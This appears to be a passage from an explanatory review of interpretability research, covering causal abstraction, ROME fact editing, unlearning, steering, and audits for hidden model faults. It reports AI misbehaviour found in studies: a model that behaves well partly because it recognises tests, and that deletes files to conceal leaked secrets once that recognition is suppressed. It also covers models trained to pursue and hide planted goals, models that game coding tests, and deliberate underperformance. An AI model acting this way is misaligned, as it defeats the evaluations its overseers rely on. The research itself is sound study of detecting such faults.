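The first swap can't distinguish between the three sums of two numbers, but the second singles out x + y. The definition requires a match for every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs if each number runs from 0 to 9. Researchers usually sample pairs instead and report the share that match, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival explanations like those in the table across the layers of a GPT-2 model trained to add.

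Causal abstraction is a stricter test than probing. A probe might find z at L just because L is correlated with it, but a swap would show that the z stored there has no effect on the output. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added x and y by that point, though, because if L merely holds them side by side, swapping both also gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues also used the method on models they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and its activations partly matched the logical steps the researchers had proposed. An older kind of network was right only 46% of the time and showed no such match. But a failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible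 explanations* points out that researchers may miss a structure by testing the wrong locations.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The tests would still be inconclusive if many contradictory explanations passed them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks has two layers of three neurons and solves "exclusive or", the same task as the lamp network.

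They first looked for circuits that do the task perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. Next they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both did, with 159 such placements in total. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

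The median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the two layers grew from two neurons each to five. None of the networks had only one explanation. This may be partly because the networks have far more capacity than the task needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four tasks. The problem isn't confined to logic puzzles, since they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unknown whether the problem would be as bad there.

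Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network in which two neurons, P and Q, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output, which would suggest that neither matters. A circuit with only P reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one with only Q. The two circuits are equally simple, and each leaves out half the mechanism.

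A different experiment distinguishes the circuits. If a researcher sets P to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with Q alone predicts 0. Setting Q to 1 instead rules out the circuit with P alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

Méloux and colleagues therefore mainly recommend using more varied interventions, though they acknowledge that in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the rival explanations. Where several explanations survive, they ask researchers to report them all, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. They would also require researchers to justify leaving parts of the network out of an explanation, and the explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

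### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction has a further weakness when researchers look for variables that are spread over many neurons. They need a mapping that translates activations into variables and back. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which amount to choosing new axes for the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways.

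Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any such limit the method becomes trivial, because under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves the task. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then work out the original input from the activations, calculate whatever the algorithm requires, and choose new activations that lead to the desired output. Because the mapping can do this computation itself, the match can be perfect even when the network does not contain the algorithm.

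Their experiments also covered networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't. They used the two-names task from the GPT-2 study and an algorithm that first checks which of the two names is repeated. Language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of tests when the mappings were complicated. But only a fully trained model matched it almost perfectly when the mappings were linear, and that match improved during training roughly as the model's performance did.

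Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that this favours linear mappings. They advise using linear mappings where there is independent reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that accuracy was low when they tested mappings on names that had not appeared in the mappings' training data. A mapping that has captured how a network works should carry over to new names, so testing on new names would at least catch the mappings that have only memorised their examples.

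### A dispute about shuffles

Several teams have also published rival explanations of small networks trained to combine shuffles. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the network must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call this group multiplication, and clock arithmetic is another example.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and find the shuffle that fits the product. This extends the clock method to other groups. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm for the same kind of network, which sorts shuffles into classes by what they do. If the first shuffle moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever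 is in place 3 to place 5, the combined shuffle must move the object from place 1 to place 5. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined shuffle. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments.

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross then proposed an explanation that drew on both, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They tested it by turning it into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. The proof has to take less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. It must rely on the explanation to save that work, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, but their own gave a strong one for many, but not all, of the networks they trained.

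Such a proof is the most demanding of these tests because it can't succeed by luck on a sample of inputs. It also requires a network small enough to analyse in full.

### Can practical success stand in for these tests?

An explanation that leads to a working intervention still needs further testing, because the intervention, like a successful activation patch, can work through parts that the unmodified model doesn't use. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute about such "dormant pathways".

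For example, suppose one activation, p, is 1 for texts about Paris and −1 for texts about Rome, but no later part of the model uses it. Another, q, is 0 for all ordinary texts, although changing it would strongly affect later layers. A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1) stores the city, and copies only the component along that direction from a Paris text to a Rome text. This changes (p, q) in the Rome text from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Now q is active, and the model outputs "Paris". The intervention worked even though neither p nor q contributed to the model's original answer.

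In the real dispute, defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the output. That is a fair answer if control is the only aim, but a researcher who wants to know how the model recalls the city would be looking in the wrong part of the model. Gao compares such fixes to repairing software by changing settings until the fault disappears, which doesn't show when the fault will return.

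Success is better evidence when the explanation predicted something people had no other reason to expect, as when the bracket circuit led Gao's team to find the failure on very long lists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a test of usefulness can produce false findings as easily as any other test, so it also needs a control. If a steering vector for honesty makes a model's answers more honest, researchers should also try random vectors of the same length. If those help just as much, the improvement may be real, but it is no evidence that the vector represents honesty.

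## Does knowing a mechanism help to repair a model?

If researchers can find where a model produces a behaviour, it seems natural to fix it there. The most careful tests of this idea concern single facts, because one question with a definite answer can check each fact.

### Changing one fact with ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used what they learned to build an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

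To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
2. The model reads the same text, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the answer.

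Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the sentence.

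ROME treats W, the second table of weights in one such MLP, as a key-value store. The key is the list of the MLP's neuron activations for the subject's name. Multiplying the key by W gives the value, a vector that the MLP adds to the running vector. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researchers need W to return a new value for the Space Needle's key.

They compute the key, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". They then search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The last step replaces W with:

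Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The method takes the difference between the target value and the value W now returns for the Space Needle's key, and adds it to the output in proportion to how closely an incoming key matches that one. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which patterns are common among keys, and C⁻¹ steers the update away from those patterns to protect other facts. The added table is rank-one, which gives the method its name.

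Suppose each vector has two numbers, C has no effect, and the Space Needle's key, k\*, is (1, 0). W currently returns (2, 1) for this key, which leads to "Seattle". If the value for "Paris" is (0, 3), the update adds the difference, (−2, 2), multiplied by the first entry of the input key. W now returns (0, 3) for the Space Needle's key, and its output for the key (0, 1) is unchanged. But the output for another landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, so the model's answer for that landmark may shift towards "Paris" too.

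Meng and colleagues measured this kind of spillover with CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. These are some of their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, with the question rephrased | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
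| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Here, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) either also changed the model's answers about many similar subjects or failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both problems. Human readers also found the text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the inserted fact than text from the restricted form of fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

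### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success suggested that locating a fact shows where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduces correctly, then tried to overwrite each one with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing is a good guide, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

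Stronger traces did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's results left little variation to explain, since its average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. But the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods, including two forms of fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was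 strongest for an artificial task in which the researchers added noise to the subject's name, as causal tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

The two papers are compatible, partly because they cover different levels of detail. Meng's team averaged traces over many facts and identified MLPs and the last token of the subject's name as the place to edit, and Hase and colleagues accept that edits work better there. But using the trace of one fact to choose the layer for editing that fact did not work.

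The design of a transformer may explain this. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an editor can outweigh a stored fact without changing it. If layer 16 adds 3 points to the score of "Seattle", changing layer 6 to add 5 points to "Paris" may be enough to make the model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They consider it incomplete, because later layers depend on earlier ones for the right information.

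Where information passes through a model is a separate question from where a change works best. Some researchers now edit models without first tracing where the information passes. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer without causal tracing.

### What follows from an edited fact

Someone who started to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would also believe it was in France and stop expecting to see it on a trip to Seattle. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and an edit that properly repairs a wrong fact should produce them.

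ROME does this poorly even for a simple reversal. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is unsurprising given the update formula, because the added table responds to the key for "Space Needle", which the model has not yet computed when a sentence begins with the city.

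An edit may also lead a model to produce false claims about related facts. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in many different wordings, as intended. It also wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. They warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new facts that have no basis. They intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to correct models on a large scale.

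### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply differently to Hase's result. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model. They attribute this to causal tracing finding the wrong part of the mechanism.

A language model recalls which sport an athlete plays in two steps. First, MLPs look up the sport and add it to the running vector at the athlete's name. Later parts then extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores each part by its effect on the output, so it tends to give higher scores to the parts that extract the sport. Editing those parts can stop the model from answering one form of question, but the fact stays in the model, and other parts may still be able to extract it.

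To find the lookup step, Guo and colleagues trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes suddenly became better at reading the sport. For more varied facts, they first identified the parts that write directly to the answer, then the MLPs that supply those parts. They fine-tuned only the lookup MLPs to make the model give false answers about 16 or 64 facts and correct answers about the rest. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model, and the same number of weights in parts chosen by causal tracing or at random. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

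After editing facts about individual athletes, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about them, a format the training had not used. Models with an edited lookup step gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. The models also differed internally. After an edit guided by causal tracing, the researchers could still use probes to read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

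In the hardest test, relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and then asked it about the other half. Since knowing one athlete's sport is little help in guessing another's, a correct answer suggests that the old fact had survived the edit. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup step.

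This is good evidence that understanding the steps of a mechanism can make an edit more robust. But the benefit was uneven, and most methods did about equally well when the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf. The relearning comparison comes from only one task, because the forgotten facts were too easy to recover in one of the others and too hard in the rest. The method also requires someone to work out the lookup step by hand for each kind of fact.

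ROME, by contrast, edits a model by adding a table of numbers to the original weights, W. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the table's simple form can reveal which layer an editor changed and what kind of fact the edit concerned. Subtracting the table would restore W exactly. That helps anyone who wants to undo a malicious edit, but it also means that ROME hides the old fact more than it removes it.

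In 2026, such repairs were still mostly a subject of research. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count them among interpretability's most useful results but call them "not yet fully practical". They add that developers still use fine-tuning and careful choice of training data to align models, meaning to get them to behave as intended.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

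Some repairs depend on a person understanding what a model's parts represent. The clearest example is SHIFT, a method introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). It starts with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography and has learned to rely on gender.

Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can then reach a perfect score on that data by detecting either profession, as intended, or gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, a classifier that used only gender would misclassify every male nurse and every female professor, so it would be right only 50% of the time.

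SHIFT repairs the classifier in these steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the language model's features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have people look at the texts on which each feature is active and judge whether it should matter for the task. Some features respond to medical or academic terms, for example, and others to "he" or to women's names.
3. Set the features that should not matter to zero. An optional further step retrains the final classifier on the features that remain.

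*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that a classifier predicted profession with 88.5% accuracy after SHIFT with ordinary SAEs. Accuracy was 76.0% on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst. Its predictions matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a classifier that ignores gender.

The repair would have been much harder with neurons instead of features. People couldn't tell from a neuron's activations whether it contributed to gender or to profession, so they had no basis for choosing which neurons to delete. For comparison, neurons were selected automatically with the help of balanced data, which the SHIFT paper describes as an unfair advantage for the neurons.

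A developer with balanced data could also make a simpler repair by training the classifier on it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same biographies to test a newer way of finding the relevant features, includes such a classifier. It treats the classifier as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor, because SHIFT is meant for cases where a developer has no balanced examples. A developer with enough of them would have little reason to study the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* gained another 1.7% in profession accuracy with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, but it replaced the human judges with an automatic search that used balanced data, and so gave up SHIFT's main advantage.

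Human judgement can also fail. In *FIND* (2020), an earlier method of the same kind, paid online workers looked at word clouds for each feature of a text classifier and voted on whether to keep it. This reduced gender bias in a classifier of biographies without badly harming its accuracy, but it increased gender bias in two classifiers that detect abusive comments. Many of the features in those two classifiers responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them. The bias mostly fell once an annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30. SAEs may separate such mixtures better, but their features can also combine concepts, like the "blue square" feature in the example of colours and shapes.

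### Steering against simpler methods

An SAE feature can also serve as a steering vector. If its label matches a concept, adding its direction to the activations should bring that concept into the model's answers.

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares steering through an SAE feature with simpler methods, such as fine-tuning the model or prompting it. Each case pairs an ordinary instruction with a concept, and the response should follow the instruction while including the concept. The benchmark rates how well the response expresses the concept and also gives an overall rating. The paper's subtitle gives the result as "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Orgad and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as showing that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering.

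*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in reply that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to a Google model with 9 billion weights, using features from two layers and labelled texts from several Stack Exchange forums. Both papers could be right if the outcome depends heavily on how researchers choose the feature, the layer and the steering strength. In that case, SAE steering can beat simple baselines when researchers make these choices well, even though it often loses to them in practice, as AxBench found.

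Neither result provides much evidence about repair, because both papers test whether a method can add a concept to a response. A developer with a faulty model usually wants to remove a behaviour and leave everything else unchanged.

### What automated researchers chose

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a recent experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The experiment gives a different kind of evidence because the agents could choose almost any technique, including steering, as long as they didn't copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

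The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Most relied on ordinary training, with 56% using fine-tuning on example answers and 28% using preference training, which rewards a model for favouring one answer over another. Activation steering was part of 24%, usually alongside training. For example, the methods for handling disguised harmful requests combined safety training with edits to a direction in the activations that controls refusal.

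The best method for sycophancy did use the model's internals. It made a copy of the model, steered the copy's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, and trained the original to imitate the copy. The repaired model therefore needed no steering when it ran. Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed:

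| What the agents could use against sycophancy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus imitation of an unsteered copy | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Steering probably accounts for much of the last step, though other techniques were also allowed in the final row. Each row comes from a single run on one model with 2 billion weights.

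For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap and relied less on interpretability. It trained the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure to lie. The training changed only the attention layers, on the theory that MLPs hold factual knowledge and should not change. It is unclear whether this restriction improved the result.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers. The best human idea for deception was similar, and its author supported it with an activation-patching result. When researchers copied activations from a neutral version of a question into a version with pressure, the model resisted the pressure 86% of the time instead of 49%. This suggested the model still had the right answer available and needed training to report it, not to learn it. Knowledge of the model's internals helped diagnose the problem, which ordinary training then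 repaired.

In a test closer to commercial practice, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change it only by writing training data. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The agent did this without examining any activations.

### What a repair needs besides a mechanism

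Knowing how a fault arises doesn't guarantee that a repair will fix every form of it and change nothing else, and a single test can't establish that it has. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on just one test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to show that a repair works across different settings and training runs, and that it beats prompting and fine-tuning.

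Side effects are harder to rule out, because a developer can only find the ones that a test covers. In Chen's main experiments, scores for following detailed instructions fell after all ten winning repairs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The repaired models still passed the check for lost abilities, which could reliably detect only declines of more than about 11 to 13 points. A model can also look safer by becoming less helpful. In a separate run on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring candidate scored 48 but exceeded the limit that the agents' supervisors had set on refusals of harmless requests. The best candidate that passed every check scored 22.

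Finally, a repair has to survive further training. Developers often keep training a model after fixing something, and users can retrain openly published models. Guo's relearning test covers a deliberate attempt to bring back specific facts. Ordinary further training might undo a repair unintentionally, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks.

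## Does looking inside find faults that outside tests miss?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" for models. This check-up would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as doctors use MRI before and after a treatment. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

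Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, but by sometime between 2030 and 2035. He wants to look inside models because outside tests are weakest at detecting deception. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. To meet his target, a method would have to find most of a model's faults, including ones that nobody suspected.

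### A model that recognised its tests

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for a model released in 2025, describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 invented situations meant to tempt it, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. But Sonnet 4.5 also said in over 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test, so it might behave differently in real use.

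Discarding those responses could still have left others in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore used an SAE to compare the finished model's activations with those of a version from earlier in its training. On tests of misbehaviour, the ten features whose activity had grown most included several for fake or fictional content.

The researchers then suppressed this recognition to see how the model behaved. They made four steering vectors from pairs of short texts. For one vector, they ran the model on "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user", recorded the activations at the last token of each text, and subtracted the second set from the first. If activations had only two numbers, say (3, 1) for the first text and (1, 1) for the second, the vector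 would be (2, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, so the remainder should mostly represent testing.

They also took ten SAE features that seemed related to fiction, fakery or tests. In each experiment they subtracted one of these 14 vectors at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, because a change that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong produces garbled text.

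Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misbehaviour back, in at most 8–9% of the situations, but most vectors did so in 1–5% or in none. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other vectors. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effect.

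One of the situations shows what the outside test could have missed. The model plays a company's AI assistant that has been giving trade secrets to students. It learns that a scan will soon expose this, and it has a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to do so and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the testing vector, it deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, although Anthropic notes that subtracting the vector might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

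The vectors might also have combined recognition of tests with good behaviour, so that subtracting them removed both. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because the texts used to make its four simple vectors mention neither good nor bad conduct. The researchers also looked for evidence in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the SAE features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance.

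The model scored well only partly because it recognised that it was being tested. On a test of research sabotage, suppressing that recognition raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test of financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team observed that the SAE features suppressed recognition no better than the simple vectors did. The SAE was useful for showing that the recognition had grown during training.

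The audit falls well short of the scan Amodei describes, which would reliably detect most problems. Testers already knew that the model recognised tests, because it repeatedly wrote that it was being tested. Looking inside the model let Anthropic estimate how much this had distorted a score. Anthropic also looked for signs of deception or secrecy in the features that had changed during training. It found none, but called these experiments "far from airtight", so the result is less reassuring than the same result from Amodei's scan would be.

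### A goal that researchers had hidden

Nobody has a full list of a real model's faults to check a diagnosis against, but researchers can plant a fault and test whether others find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei says that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

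*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first read documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The invented paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal why.

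Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in this game and its early successors depended heavily on access to the model's training data. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the documents about the invented paper, but failed with an SAE that had never processed them. The SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that spelled out the problem, and someone auditing an ordinary model can't count on finding such documents.

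Outside methods also have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to do this.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench is a collection of models for an AI agent to investigate instead, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models by giving copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only praise.

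The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one version then had moderate training against confessing, and the other had a more effective kind. The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and needed one to be right to succeed.

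| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
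| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. The five internal tools included SAEs, steering and a method that describes activations in words. They raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only moderate training against confessing. They lowered success by three to four percentage points where the training against confessing was more effective. No tool of either kind helped much with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then had the more effective training.

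Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. SAEs sometimes gave useful clues that the agent missed. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

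In other cases the internal tools clearly helped. The agent found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 investigations when it just chatted with the model. With an SAE it succeeded in eight, and with the method that describes activations in words, in 14. Two of the outside tools with a helper did slightly better, with 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. When a helper prompted the model to write the user's next message, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

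AuditBench's results depend partly on how much work went into each tool. The successful outside tools were no better than plain chat until Sheshadri and colleagues added the helper, so better engineering or a more capable agent might improve the internal tools too. But the planted behaviours may favour internal tools. Training on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

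### Putting activations into words

Some internal tools produce output that itself needs a lot of interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs as still complex. Two recent methods produce ordinary sentences instead.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the question and add a recorded activation, v, to the oracle's running vector, h, at each placeholder:

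h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula scales the recorded activation to the length of h, the vector it is added to. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle learned from about a million examples, in which it answered questions about texts and instructions or predicted the words before or after those whose activations were recorded.

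Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that hide information. When a model hinted at a word but never stated it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For models that follow a hidden coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The best outside method asked the model to complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of three kinds of secret.

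*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle's answers are hard to evaluate because it might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. An auditor could then learn just as much by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They recorded activations for a sentence that gave only a person's name and asked the oracle for the other facts. For the three openly available models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. The information must have come from the model's weights, since the sentence didn't contain it. But the models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly.

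Oracles also often guess without marking their answers as uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues add that oracles may be the wrong tool for many practical problems. For example, an oracle could detect when a model was making up facts, but simple prompting also did this well.

The first part of a natural language autoencoder, a copy of the model under study, turns an activation into a short description without needing a question. The second part, made from the model's earlier layers, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, training brings the reconstruction closer to the original. On a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

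The score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code, and some early attempts did produce garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of texts. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

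The researchers also tested whether a description matches something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 is asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the new rhyme fitted the edited description, usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

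### Descriptions with invented details

Many of the descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description falsely stated that the text referred to a particular chronicle. The error rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and then test the resulting idea with another method.

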